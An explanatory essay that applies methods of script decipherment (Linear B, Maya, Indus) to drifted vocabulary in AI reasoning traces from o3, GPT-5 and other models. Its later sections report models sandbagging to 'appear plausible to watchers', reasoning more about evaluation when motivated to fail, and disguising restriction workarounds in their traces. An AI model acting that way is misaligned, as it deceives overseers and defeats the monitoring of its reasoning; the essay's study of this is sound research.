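# What script decipherment can teach about reading unusual words in AI reasoning traces

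## Unread scripts and unusual reasoning text

Decipherment is the recovery of meaning from writing that nobody alive can read. Its best-known successes include Egyptian hieroglyphs, the cuneiform of the Near East, the Linear B tablets of Bronze Age Greece and the glyphs of the Maya. Many AI language models write out their working before they answer a question. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, sometimes moves so far from ordinary English that human readers can't follow it, a problem that has drawn attention since 2025. Safety researchers use reasoning traces to judge what a model intends and what it may do next, and illegible passages make those judgments uncertain.

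METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, came across such a passage in 2025 while testing OpenAI's GPT-5. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, reproduce a few lines of it, beginning:

> Wanted ' ". Ok. But forging above ' ". Ear illusions.

A reader can recover a little from this. The model is probably working on a programming task, because the phrase "final code steps" appears soon after, and "Ok" seems to mark a point as settled before the text moves on. The stray quotation marks seem to stand in for missing words. They follow "Wanted", where English grammar requires an object, and later "We'll", where it requires a verb, so they are unlikely to replace one particular word. A reader can't tell from the passage what was wanted, what was being forged or what an ear illusion might be.

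OpenAI's earlier model o3 produced similar text. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025), by 1a3orn, who writes on the forum LessWrong, quotes a trace that starts with a clear thought about whether an unnamed "they" will rely only on certain tests, and then continues "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". 1a3orn finds it hard to see how this could be thinking at all.

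### Tokens, traces and training

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. It has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and produces text one token at a time, choosing each one based on all the text before it, including its own output. A reasoning trace can therefore affect the answer as well as record how the model reached it.

Models first learn to write from very large amounts of human text, and for that reason their traces start out in ordinary language. Developers then improve their reasoning with outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem that has a checkable answer, a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that successful attempts become more likely. In the simple version that Sullivan and Koller analyse, a correct answer earns a reward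 of 1 and any other answer earns 0. Let x be the problem, z a reasoning trace and y the correct answer. Training then raises the probability

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over every possible trace z. Each trace contributes according to how likely the model is to write it and how likely the correct answer is to follow it. Nothing in the formula measures whether a person could understand z.

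As 1a3orn explains, this kind of training also makes everything the model did during a successful attempt slightly more likely, including accidental stumbles. Language drift is the movement of a model's wording or word meanings away from human usage, and the resulting habits make up the model's reasoning dialect.

Some drift is mild. Users of Anthropic's Claude models complain about an idiosyncratic style they call "Claudish" and have built tools to translate it. Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. A programmer would understand this without help. The drift in the GPT-5 passage is severe.

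### Kinds of writing and kinds of problem

Writing systems differ in what a single sign stands for. In *The Decipherment of Linear B*, Chadwick (1958), a classicist who worked with the script's decipherer, Michael Ventris, describes three basic methods. In a word-sign system, each sign represents a word. Chinese is the main living example, and a literate reader must learn several thousand signs. English also has a few word-signs, such as the numeral 5, which French and Russian readers understand but pronounce differently. In a syllabary, each sign represents a syllable, so "individual" would take five signs (in-di-vi-du-al). The Japanese kana syllabary has forty-eight signs. In an alphabet, each sign represents a single consonant or vowel. Alphabets need the fewest signs, and English uses twenty-six.

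Because these methods need different numbers of signs, a simple count often shows which kind of script a scholar is facing. Zender (2017), in *Theory and Method in Maya Decipherment*, gives the usual ranges: fewer than forty signs suggest an alphabet, forty to a hundred a syllabary, and more than a few hundred a mixture of word-signs and sound-signs. Linear B has about eighty-nine signs, which pointed to a syllabary well before anyone could read it, although Chadwick complains that many would-be decipherers ignored this clue.

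To understand a text, a reader needs to know both its script and its language. In *Records, Writing, and Decipherment*, Gelb therefore sorts decipherment problems into four cases, according to whether the script and the language are known.

If the script and the language are both known, there is nothing to decipher, though the text may still be useful. Phoenician written in Greek letters, for instance, preserves evidence of pronunciation that normal Phoenician spelling leaves out.

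An unknown script may record a known language. When the German scholar Georg Friedrich Grotefend worked on the Old Persian inscriptions in 1802, nobody could read their cuneiform signs. Proper names gave scholars a starting point, and they could then understand most of the language with the help of the Avesta, the Zoroastrian scriptures, which are written in a related language.

Etruscan is the reverse case. Scholars can read its inscriptions aloud because the Etruscans used a modified Greek alphabet. Many inscriptions survive, but scholars still have only an elementary understanding of the language because no known language is close enough to explain its words.

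In the hardest case, both the script and the language are unknown. The most famous example is the script of the Indus civilisation, which flourished some four thousand years ago in what is now Pakistan and north-west India. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) lists the obstacles: the inscriptions typically run to about five signs, no one has found a translation of any of them, and scholars disagree about which language the Indus people spoke. In November 2026 the data scientist Siva Raj announced that, with Claude's help, he and a collaborator could read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions, and that Tamil fitted them best. Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, then ran the same code with Japanese and got a Japanese reading of a seal that had been read in Tamil. Since the method can produce readings in either language, it gives little reason to believe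 the Tamil one.

Linear B also looked like a case of unknown script and unknown language until 1952, when Ventris found that its language was Greek.

### Where the reasoning dialect belongs

The reasoning dialect does not fit neatly into any of Gelb's cases. It is written in the ordinary Latin alphabet, and most of it is English, with English grammar and words in their usual senses. The difficulty is a limited number of words, scattered through readable text, that have changed their meaning or perhaps lost it. Etruscan is the closest comparison, because its readers can also pronounce a word without knowing what it means, but they have no plain prose around the word to help them.

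Chadwick remarks that one can imagine understanding texts in an unknown language without discovering the sound of a single sign. Reading reasoning traces is normally similar. The reader already knows how the unusual words sound, but this does not help, and the whole task is to find a gloss, a plain-language meaning, for each one.

Some of these words hardly look unusual. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (2026) studied traces from part of o3's training and found that "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly referred to whatever might be monitoring or grading the model from outside the task's scenario. 1a3orn quotes a trace in which o3 discusses giving deliberately poor predictions while trying to "appear plausible to watchers". An English speaker reads past such words easily, and the researchers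 needed extensive manual review to notice that they had acquired a special use.

By contrast, "illusions", "overshadows" and "disclaim" are easy to pick out by comparing word frequencies in traces with those in general web text, but they sometimes occur in what the researchers call degenerate reasoning, where there may be no meaning to find. "Vantage" occurs both in degenerate passages and in ones where it can be interpreted. In one test, the model was instructed not to run code for its intermediate calculations, and its trace included the concern that overseers "can inspect vantage of conversation". Something like "view" or "record" would fit there, but neither helps explain the word in the chain of "illusions" and "marinade" that 1a3orn quotes.

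Proper names can also shift in meaning. METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly identified that it was being evaluated but named the wrong organisation as the evaluator, such as Redwood Research, a real AI safety group. The model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing, so it may have had the facts right and used the name in a wider sense. A reader has to work out what the name means before deciding whether the model was wrong.

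Although the script of the GPT-5 specimen is known, the specimen uses quotation marks in a way that is unfamiliar to readers of English.

### How the two problems differ

Chadwick compares unreadable scripts with secret codes but warns against taking the comparison too far, because people design codes to baffle investigators, whereas scripts are puzzling only by accident. Reasoning traces probably resemble scripts in this respect, although 1a3orn lists deliberate obfuscation as one of six possible causes of the strange text.

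Researchers who study reasoning traces have several large advantages over those who study ancient tablets. They can, for example, make a model write again under conditions they choose, whereas no one can ask a palace clerk at Knossos to redo an inventory for a different purpose. The OpenAI researchers gave a model the same set of questions in two versions. One version warned the model that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, and the other that scoring below the threshold would. As training went on, the model reasoned much more about being evaluated, but only in the version that gave it a motive to do badly.

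AI reasoning text is also abundant. The Phaistos Disc, a small clay disc from Minoan Crete, carries 241 impressions of 45 different signs, and a model produces more text than that in a few seconds. The disc is still unread, according to Ancient Origins' *Was the Phaistos Disk Written in a Secret Script*, and Crete has yielded little else like it.

Researchers with access to a model can also record or alter its activations, the large sets of numbers it computes as it processes each token. Activations are extra evidence, but they also need interpreting, and it is less certain that researchers can do that. The OpenAI team tried "steering" o3, which means pushing its activations in a chosen direction while it runs. They took the direction from pairs of texts that contrasted evaluation with real deployment. Steering made the model behave better on some tests and worse on others, and in a few cases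 pushing in either direction removed the bad behaviour. The researchers took these results as support for their view that "evaluation versus deployment" was the wrong concept for this model.

The comparison is less favourable on audience. Clerks wrote the Linear B tablets for a palace administration, and their colleagues had to be able to read the accounts, which kept usage steady across the community. A reasoning trace only has to be usable by the model writing it. An experiment by Sullivan and Koller suggests that even a closely related model may interpret it poorly. They trained small Llama and Gemma models on school mathematics problems, five times each from the same starting point, and had the other four runs predict each run's answer from part of its trace. Runs trained on outcomes alone were worse at predicting each other's answers than runs trained to imitate worked solutions. A third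 model, Qwen, showed the opposite, and all three were tiny by current standards, so the finding may not carry over to large models. The two specimens quoted earlier even hint at some shared vocabulary, since "illusions" occurs in the traces of both o3 and GPT-5.

### Six conditions

The argument for applying decipherment methods to reasoning traces starts from how general those methods are. Scholars made the decisive advances on Linear B and Maya writing within a year of each other, in different hemispheres and on unrelated languages, and Zender describes the underlying theories and methods as fundamentally identical. Methods that work on such different material must depend on whether the text and the surrounding evidence meet certain conditions, rather than on the peculiarities of one script. One can check reasoning traces for the same conditions.

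The best-known list of this kind comes from the Mayanist Michael Coe, who named five "pillars" of successful decipherment: a known type of script, a large enough corpus (the body of text available for study), a known language, a known cultural context, and a bilingual text or some comparable constraint. Zender treats the pillars both as preconditions for attempting a decipherment and as measures of how much it can recover. Etruscan lacks only the known language, so scholars can pronounce it but barely understand it.

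Coe's list needs some adjustment for reasoning traces. The type of script is known and the language is mostly English, but readers of traces can't assume some things that a student of inscriptions often can, such as that the text has a meaning. Six conditions suit the problem better.

1. Sound copies and a sign list. Decipherers need accurate copies of the texts and an agreed inventory of the distinct signs, with variants of the same sign grouped together. Without these they cannot say whether two passages contain the same thing.

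2. Text that carries meaning. In 1930 the Swedish archaeologist Axel Persson read the name of the god Poseidon on the rim of a jar from Asine in southern Greece. Ventris later examined the jar and decided that the marks were not writing at all, and might be a kind of doodling.

3. Regular usage. A word has to behave consistently enough for its surroundings to reveal its function. Investigators identified the Linear B words for "total" before they could pronounce them, because they stood in front of the sum at the foot of a list.

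4. An outside anchor. Some fact from beyond the unread text, such as a translation, a name or a picture, must fix the value of part of it. Zender quotes the Hittite scholar Johannes Friedrich: "nothing can be deciphered out of nothing".

5. A way to test readings. A proposed reading should face evidence that played no part in producing it. Chadwick gives the case of a word whose position in the tablets marks it as an occupation. If the sound values, worked out separately, then turn it into "cow-herds", the reading gains real support.

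6. Enough text while the code stays fixed. Any code will yield in theory to someone with enough examples of it, Chadwick observes, and only two defences are complete: to keep changing the system, or to make it so complicated that sufficient material never accumulates. A large corpus is therefore of limited help if the meanings of its words changed while it was growing.

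## How the vocabulary of reasoning traces changes during training

Decipherment is especially hard when words change meaning while the corpus is growing, and OpenAI's o3 shows that this can happen within one training run. OpenAI saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, at successive points during a stage of outcome-based reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Researchers can give each checkpoint the same tests to see when a word became common and what it referred to at the time.

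### Four words in o3's traces

Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" across these checkpoints in five test scenarios. In one, the model fills in a survey about the powers it would like to have, and can then send different answers to a safety board. In the others, it can falsify a log, claim to have finished an impossible coding task, do badly in a quiz on purpose, or betray a partner in a repeated game. OpenAI had not trained the model on such scenarios. The researchers chose these five partly for technical convenience.

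The researchers classified each use of a word by whether it referred to something inside the scenario's story or outside it. A scoreboard showing the two players' points is inside the story, for example, while one on which the model's developers record its behaviour is outside it. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Schoen of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, explains that a language model made these judgements. All four words were rare in the early checkpoints, but both their frequency and the share of outside uses then rose. At first, Schoen says, a "watcher" might be whatever checked the answer to the problem at hand.

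This result could mean that the model gave "watchers" a new sense, or that it kept the English sense and had more to say about being watched. Explicit remarks that a scenario looked like an alignment test did rise over the same training, from 2% to 20.6% of samples on alignment evaluations. In the log scenario, reasoning about oversight increased while the traces stayed about the same length, so longer traces can't explain that increase. "Watchers" is therefore weak evidence of a change in meaning, since an English speaker might well use it for overseers. "Aggregator" is stronger evidence because people don't ordinarily call an examiner an aggregator.

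The model also used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, although their meanings differ in ordinary English. In one trace, it used both "the evaluation" and "the training environment" while discussing how a single response would be scored. A reader who looks for a separate meaning in each term will find distinctions that the model wasn't making.

The researchers picked out "disclaim" and "illusions" by comparison with web text from 2017, before language models could have influenced it. An earlier study by Schoen and colleagues found "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as frequent as in web text. A count can show that an ordinary noun such as "watchers" has become more common, but someone has to read the passages to learn what it refers to. Anyone who compiles a word list for another model by counting alone will find its strange words but miss familiar words that it uses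 with strange meanings.

The strange words increased during capabilities training too. Schoen says in the Cognitive Revolution interview that they were at first about as frequent as in web text, then rose steeply. Per token of reasoning, they were more frequent on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, than on the alignment tests, so they can't be a vocabulary just for talking about being tested. The mix varied by task, with "illusions" dominating in some and "marinade" in others.

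Schoen later found that the repetitive loops have a different history from the words in them. Strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" are much more common in traces from after safety training, when OpenAI had fine-tuned the model directly on reasoning text. The increase surprised Schoen, but it does not establish whether the loops serve a function in the reasoning. The traces of the released o3 are therefore the product of at least two stages of training, and the changes in "watchers" and "scoreboard" happened in the earlier one.

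The share of samples with reasoning about oversight also changed between the last of these checkpoints and the released model. It fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in the log scenario but rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the quiz. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the model stopped thinking about oversight in the log scenario or only stopped writing about it. So when a word disappears from later traces, the model may still be thinking about what the word referred to.

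### How much drift the reward permits

The o3 study records what happened in one model. Sullivan and Koller instead work out mathematically how far a model's language could shift under a given kind of training.

They first need a measure of drift. Let H(z, y | x) be the probability that a person given problem x would write the trace z and the answer y, and let π(z, y | x) be the model's probability of writing them. The drift of the model is

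LD(π) = E_x [ Σ H(z, y | x) × ln( H(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of trace and answer, and E_x is the average over problems. The quantity in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. It is zero when the model writes exactly as people do, and it grows as the model assigns less probability to what people would write.

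Because the formula weights everything by H, it mainly measures the loss of human writing and gives less weight to new habits. A model that writes like a person one time in ten and produces gibberish the other nine has a drift of at most ln 10, or about 2.3. But a model that can never produce one particular sentence that people occasionally write has infinite drift, even if the rest of its prose is normal. A change in what "watchers" means affects the total only if it changes the words or answers that appear with the word.

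Sullivan and Koller's first theorem concerns outcome-based training. They represent a training run as a series of checkpoints π₀, …, πₙ in which the expected reward never falls. Across all such runs from a given starting model,

sup LD(πₙ) = ∞

so drift has no upper limit. The proof constructs a run that demonstrates it. For each problem, take the trace that a person would be least likely to write, and put the correct answer after it. Then move the model's probability towards that pair, a little at each step. The reward never falls, because the answer is right, but every other trace becomes vanishingly unlikely and the drift grows without end. A model could finish up writing one fixed string of nonsense before each correct answer and still get full marks.

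Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions word by word, behaves differently. Here each checkpoint must fit the solutions at least as well as the one before it. Theorem 2 states that for any such set of solutions and any starting model there is a finite number γ with

sup LD(πₙ) ≤ γ

The solutions are a fixed distance γ from human language, and on average the model can't end up further from the solutions than it began. But γ may be large, particularly if the solutions are oddly written, and Sullivan and Koller accept that a single fine-tuning run may drift more than a single reinforcement-learning run. The theorem is therefore consistent with the loops that appeared in o3 after fine-tuning.

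Theorem 3 is about the price of limiting drift. Write R(π) for the expected reward. For every limit ε ≥ 0 there is a looser limit δ > ε such that

max R(π) with LD(π) ≤ δ  >  max R(π) with LD(π) ≤ ε

Whatever limit a developer sets on drift, relaxing it far enough would allow a higher score. The proof starts from a perfect model, which gives the best answer to every problem with certainty. People sometimes give other answers, so the perfect model assigns zero probability to things people write, and its drift is infinite. Blending a little of the perfect model into the best model within the limit ε raises the score. Since no model within the limit can score higher than the best one, the blend must be outside it.

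Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers must accept more and more drift if they want to keep improving models this way, and they doubt that traces will stay readable. But the theorem is weaker evidence about readability than it looks, because all the drift in the proof can come from the answers. Suppose that people get a yes-or-no question right 80% of the time, whatever they write beforehand, and that a model writes exactly the traces they would write but gets it right 99% of the time. The model's drift is about 0.43. It rises to about 1.34 at 99.99% accuracy, and keeps rising without limit as accuracy approaches 100%, even though the traces stay the same.

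They acknowledge this and reply that on problems most people can't solve, human-like traces would usually be wrong, so a model that writes such traces and still answers correctly must be interpreting them in some new way. But the model could instead write sound reasoning in plain English that few people would have thought of. That would also count as drift under the definition, even though a person could read it easily.

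They are more cautious about causes. The lack of an upper limit on drift doesn't determine how far a typical run will drift, and some research suggests that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. They hypothesize that drift is a side effect of learning something new. If the starting model can already do a task, training only has to make the successful behaviour more frequent, and the language hardly needs to change.

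### Testing three small models

To test this, Sullivan and Koller used the small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each, and school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection. They ran each kind of training five times on each model, for a total of thirty runs.

Nobody can calculate H, so the researchers measured legibility instead. They cut each trace off at ten points, from the beginning to nine-tenths of the way through, and showed each fragment without the question to three other small models. These models had to predict the answer the original model would give, whether or not it was correct. Legibility in the table is the outcome-trained runs' score minus the fine-tuned runs' score, summarised across the ten cuts as the area under a curve. A negative number means outcome-based training made the traces harder to follow.

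| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training: first answer / last answer | 6% / 2% | 2% / 1% | 41% / 20% |
| Accuracy after outcome-based training | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility difference, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility difference, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Legibility to sibling runs, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
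| Legibility to sibling runs, similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

The table has two accuracy figures for the untrained models because, after answering, they kept generating new questions and answers. Before training, Qwen's first or last answer was right about 61% of the time, so much of its later improvement came from learning to stop after the first one. Llama and Gemma started at 8% and 3% on the same measure and had to learn something closer to a new skill. As the hypothesis predicts, their traces became harder to follow, while Qwen's did not. Gemma drifted less than Llama, perhaps because it succeeded so rarely that training had little to reinforce.

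Lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the gap, because the gap remained when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints with similar scores. They also checked that the models used their traces, and found that giving a model a trace from elsewhere made its original answer less probable.

Changed language is hard to tell from bad reasoning. In one trace, an outcome-trained Llama model confuses the cost of a dog, which the problem doesn't mention, with the cost of grooming it. Sullivan and Koller interpret this as a shift in what the words refer to, but it could equally be a mistake, since the model gets three in four problems wrong. The legibility score would fall in either case. Three models are also too few to establish that novelty made the difference, since Qwen differs from the other two in more than its starting ability.

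The last two rows of the table give the results when runs of the same model were given one another's traces. Sullivan and Koller infer from them that each outcome-trained Llama and Gemma run had drifted in its own direction. If large models behave similarly, a glossary made for one will be of little use for related models. The vocabulary shared by o3 and GPT-5 is weak evidence against this, because OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 partly on o3's traces, as 1a3orn suspects.

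None of the small models produced anything as obscure as the GPT-5 passage. The thirty runs also do not test Theorem 3. Testing it would require training models under different limits on drift and comparing their scores, and Sullivan and Koller say they intend to add such experiments.

### Traces in more than one language

R1-Zero, a much larger model, is a clearer example of training with no pressure on wording. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning to a base model without first showing it any worked reasoning. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the traces became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

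The training procedure helps to explain how such habits can take hold. For each question, DeepSeek sampled sixteen attempts and gave attempt i, with reward rᵢ, the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Every token in the attempt receives this score, including stray Chinese phrases. The procedure also applies a small penalty for moving away from a reference model, which might have limited changes in the language. But DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run, so small changes could accumulate.

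Some of the changes were harmless. At one point R1-Zero suddenly began to write "wait" much more often when checking its work. A frequency count would pick this up as readily as "marinade", but "wait" keeps its usual meaning, so any reader understands it.

To make the reasoning of its next model, R1, more readable, DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning. It then added a reward for keeping to one language, equal to the proportion of words in the trace that were in the target language. DeepSeek found that this reward slightly reduced performance, which Sullivan and Koller regard as consistent with Theorem 3. The same reward would do little about o3's vocabulary, because "vantage", "illusions" and "watchers" are all English words and would earn full credit.

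It is uncertain whether language mixing should count as drift, since bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence, as Sullivan and Koller point out. DeepSeek did not measure how much mixing occurred. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) systematically studied several languages under the same training method and found that the reasoning reverted to whichever language had dominated the model's original training text, which involves no new vocabulary.

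OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex (2026) reports Apollo Research's finding that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, about 34 times the rate for GPT-5 (0.016%). The foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, and they were more common when the reasoning had degenerated into loops. Such words are the easiest part of a dialect to gloss because dictionaries for them already exist. However, the count excludes foreign words written in Latin letters and English words with altered meanings.

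### Is drift the default?

Schoen believes that outcome-based training changes the meanings of words unless a developer prevents it. He doesn't claim that models invent a language from nothing, and he thinks easy remedies probably exist. His main evidence is o3 before its safety training and R1-Zero, whose readability DeepSeek had to repair. When a lab's traces are in clean, polite English, he suspects the lab has put pressure on the reasoning text, directly or indirectly.

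The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist sees o3 as the exception, because traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and several other families are much closer to ordinary English, although some of those models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. If o3's style were the default, another laboratory should have produced it by following a simple training recipe without worrying about readability. R1-Zero was trained more or less that way, but nostalgebraist finds its traces much easier to read than o3's, even those from before o3's safety training. Nostalgebraist thinks it more likely that the style of reasoning depends on details of each model's starting point and training, since the reward doesn't determine it.

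1a3orn largely agrees, and puts particular weight on the text a model sees just before reinforcement learning, which may include traces from its predecessor. Strange habits could then pass from one generation to the next, so 1a3orn treats o3 and the GPT-5 models as a single piece of evidence. The only independent support 1a3orn recognises for truly alien reasoning is Arun Jose's legibility study, whose results 1a3orn has not managed to reproduce. 1a3orn regards "watchers" as jargon, a slightly specialised term for the grader of a kind that children could easily invent.

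nostalgebraist also objects to the way Schoen handles the evidence. If unreadable traces support his view and readable ones only show that a developer intervened, no observation of a released model could count against it. Schoen can answer this for R1, because DeepSeek published what it did. For most other models, outsiders don't know what pressure the traces were under. Anthropic's readable traces settle little, since the company rewarded good reasoning text in earlier models and used their traces to teach later ones. The effect of such pressure isn't predictable either, as the loops in o3 show.

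The two sides disagree largely because they have different phenomena in mind. Schoen has the better case on modest changes in the meaning of familiar words. Something like this happened in the o3 checkpoints before safety training, and he and Nitishinskaya report that models in more recent runs also came to reason more about oversight. The critics are more convincing on passages like the chain of "illusions" and "marinade", since other laboratories' models don't seem to produce them. Sullivan and Koller's results favour neither side outright, because drift in their experiments depended on the model and the task. A decisive test would train one large model several times from the same starting point, with and without pressure on its reasoning text, but nobody in the dispute can cite such a test.

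### Readable traces that reveal less

More readable traces may not be a good sign. Schoen told Cognitive Revolution that messy reasoning worries him less than tidy reasoning, because he takes the mess as a sign that nobody has trained the model to make its thoughts look acceptable. He cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Fable was the least likely of the models to mention in its traces that it was cheating.

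OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a related problem. Astra's traces are shorter and less informative than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more of them are empty or nearly so. Most of the difference disappears when OpenAI compares traces of equal length, but on a few tests Astra's remain harder to use as evidence. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant pressure on the traces by grading them directly, but other parts of training could have influenced them indirectly, such as earlier models' traces in the training data.

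Astra can also change how it writes its reasoning on request. OpenAI told models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lower-case letters. For traces of between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When OpenAI told the three models to think about anything except a trivia question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. The trace was clear but unrelated to the answer. The question needed little reasoning, though, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide its working for a harder problem inside unrelated text.

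Astra's ordinary traces can also mislead, though less noticeably. On impossible coding tasks, Sol tends to write explicitly that it is getting round a restriction, while Astra often describes the same sort of workaround as normal code modularisation (dividing a program into parts). OpenAI doesn't think this is necessarily deliberate. A frequency count would not flag such a passage, and a reader would notice nothing odd without checking it against the code.

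## Sound copies and a list of signs

A count of how often o3 wrote "overshadow" depends on which stretches of text are treated as the same word. People studying Linear B had the same problem with signs, and they couldn't trust their statistics until Emmett Bennett, an American classicist, had worked out which written forms were the same sign.

### Bennett's sign list

Arthur Evans, who began excavating the tablets at Knossos in 1900, persuaded a press to cast special type for the script. Chadwick reports that many of the characters were just variants of one another. The drawings of the tablets were also poor, because Evans seems to have left most of them to assistants, and unfamiliar signs are very hard to draw accurately. After Evans died in 1941, his friend John Myres took over the unfinished edition, *Scripta Minoa II*. Myres was too infirm to go to Crete, so he had to rely on Evans's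 drawings. The book came out in 1952, before anyone had systematically checked it against the tablets. It sometimes confuses different signs and lists variants of the same sign separately.

Either mistake spoils the statistics. Suppose two signs occur 100 times each, and one starts a word 40 times while the other never does. An editor who merges them will record one sign that starts a word in 20% of its occurrences, when the true rates are 40% and 0%. If the editor instead splits one sign into two, a word that two scribes wrote in slightly different hands can look like two words with the same beginning and different endings. This resembles inflection, the changing of word endings to express grammar. Alice Kober's evidence that Linear B recorded an inflected language included groups of words that differed in this way, so wrongly split signs could have created the appearance of inflection where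 there was none.

Bennett, who had worked on Japanese codes during the Second World War, sorted the signs by comparing them and published his list in 1951 with the tablets from Pylos, on the Greek mainland. People can recognise a letter in different handwritings because they know the alphabet and can guess the word, but Bennett didn't know how many signs there were or how any word sounded. Palaima (2017) writes in *Emmett L. Bennett, Jr., Michael G.F. Ventris, Alice E. Kober, Cryptanalysis, Decipherment* that Bennett's identification of variants removed "noise" from the data. Pooling material with Kober also helped. She gave him 1,800 inscriptions from Knossos, and he gave her 636 of the fuller tablets from Pylos.

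Myres's own list, *The Minoan Linear Signary*, arranges the signs by shape, starting with those made of a few straight strokes. This makes an unfamiliar sign easy to look up, but similarity in shape doesn't show that the scribes regarded two forms as the same sign. Rare signs are hard to classify under any method. Chadwick could not say whether signs 18 and 19 in the standard numbering were separate signs or variants of 17, because each occurs only a few times. Ferrara, Montecchi and Valério (2021) still faced this problem when they went sign by sign through the inventory of Cretan Hieroglyphic, an older script from the same island. They had particular trouble with signs found only once, and concluded that some uncertain examples were more likely to be Linear A.

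It is safer to transcribe in too much detail than in too little. An editor can later merge two forms that were kept apart, but must go back to the tablets to separate two that were merged.

### What counts as one sign in a trace

A model's fixed inventory of tokens is an imperfect sign list for its reasoning traces, because tokens don't correspond neatly to words. For o3, "overshadow" with a space before it is a single token, but "overshadows" in the same position is split into three tokens, " overs", "had" and "ows". The two words look like forms of one verb, but they have no tokens in common.

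An analyst can reasonably count them either way. Training adjusts the probability of tokens, so o3 could have picked up a habit of using " overshadow" that doesn't extend to the three pieces of "overshadows". But o3 also writes "overshadows" where "overrides" would be more natural, which suggests that the habit is tied to the word rather than to one token. Counting the two forms separately leaves both possibilities open.

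Spelling raises similar questions. o3 often capitalizes "Myself" in the middle of a sentence, and a program that lowercases the text before counting words would merge it with the ordinary "myself". The traces also contain "ChatGP", surely a variant of "ChatGPT", and "glimps", which may be a variant of "glimpse" or may have become a separate word.

Bennett's difficulty was that one sign could take several forms. Traces add the opposite difficulty, because different sequences of tokens can look identical on the page. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) calls the sequence that a model's tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) normally produces the canonical one, t_c. It measures how far another sequence t with the same spelling departs from it by the number of extra tokens:

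d(t) = |t| − |t_c|

If a model wrote " overshadow" as three tokens instead of the usual one, d would be 2, but the text would look the same to a reader. Models learn from canonical sequences but still give other sequences for the same text some probability, so they can occasionally write them. In *Say Anything but This* (2026), a model that had to replace certain words in a passage sometimes returned the same word in different tokens.

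The published text therefore doesn't show which tokens the model wrote. "Disclaimers" could be " disclaimer" plus "s", or " disclaim" plus "ers", and only the second contains one of o3's strange tokens. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) discusses the same problem in training, where engineers call it "retokenization drift". A system that saves a model's output as text and later converts it back to tokens may train the model on tokens it never produced. The effect on reading traces is probably small, since models mostly cope well with familiar text divided in unusual ways, but the same paper cites a finding that a model may answer an unsafe request in non-canonical tokens after refusing the same request in canonical ones.

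The choice of unit can also reverse a conclusion. In *The unintelligibility is ours*, 1a3orn gave DeepSeek V3.2 puzzles about the order of events named after animals, and the model began to shorten the names, writing "Dg" for "Dog" and "Fs" for "Fish". These abbreviations use fewer letters but more tokens, since "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the names written out. A count of letters could suggest that the model was starting to develop a compressed private language, especially as DeepSeek penalised long traces in training. Because the abbreviations saved no tokens, 1a3orn concludes that the model was imitating the way people abbreviate in hurried notes.

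### Summaries, excerpts and selected examples

Most people outside the AI companies can't check such details because they never see the original traces. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) left out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because the companies give outsiders summaries of the reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. Summaries are particularly bad copies for this purpose because the summarizer is likely to replace an odd word with a normal one or drop it.

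Excerpts keep the original wording but lose the context. Evans's record of one Knossos tablet lacked the tablet's left-hand end, which Chadwick recognised in the Iraklion museum in 1955 and joined to the rest. The rest of the GPT-5 trace that METR excerpted is not publicly available, though OpenAI may still have it.

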